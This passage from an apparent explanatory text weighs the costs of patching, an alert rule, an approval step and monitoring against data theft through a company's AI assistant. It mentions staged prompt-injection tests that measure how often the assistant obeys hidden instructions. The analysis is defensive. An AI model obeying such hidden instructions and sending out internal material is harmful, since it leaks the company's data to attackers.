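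The old threat has the larger expected loss, but the choice between measures depends on how much each would reduce the loss. Suppose $60,000 spent on faster patching would lower the chance of a break-in from 10% to 7%, saving $90,000 a year. The same money would pay for the analysts' time on the alert rule. The rule can't undo the first theft but might prevent later ones. If it halved the damage, it would save between $5,000 and $100,000 a year, and would save more than patching only if the likelihood of a theft was above 9%.

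A cheaper option is to require approval before the assistant sends internal material outside the company. This might cost $10,000 a year, mostly in employees' time, and halve the likelihood of a theft. It would pay for itself if the likelihood without the approval step was above 1%, which is true for most of the range. Across the whole range, the result would run from a loss of $5,000 a year to a gain of $90,000.

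Approval also makes the alert rule less valuable, because less risk is left to reduce. The rule would now save at most $50,000, which is less than it costs. On these figures, the company should pay for approval and faster patching but not for daily monitoring of the assistant. If a theft would cost $10 million instead, the rule could save up to $250,000 a year, and the company would have a good reason to pay for all three.

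The least certain figure in this calculation is the likelihood of a theft, since the highest estimate could be 20 times the lowest. The company can narrow that range a little by staging attacks to measure how often the assistant obeys a hidden instruction, but it can't learn this way how often real attackers will try. It should also keep the assistant's records, even if it doesn't pay anyone to watch them. When somebody publishes a new method of attack, the company can search the records for earlier cases and revise its estimate.
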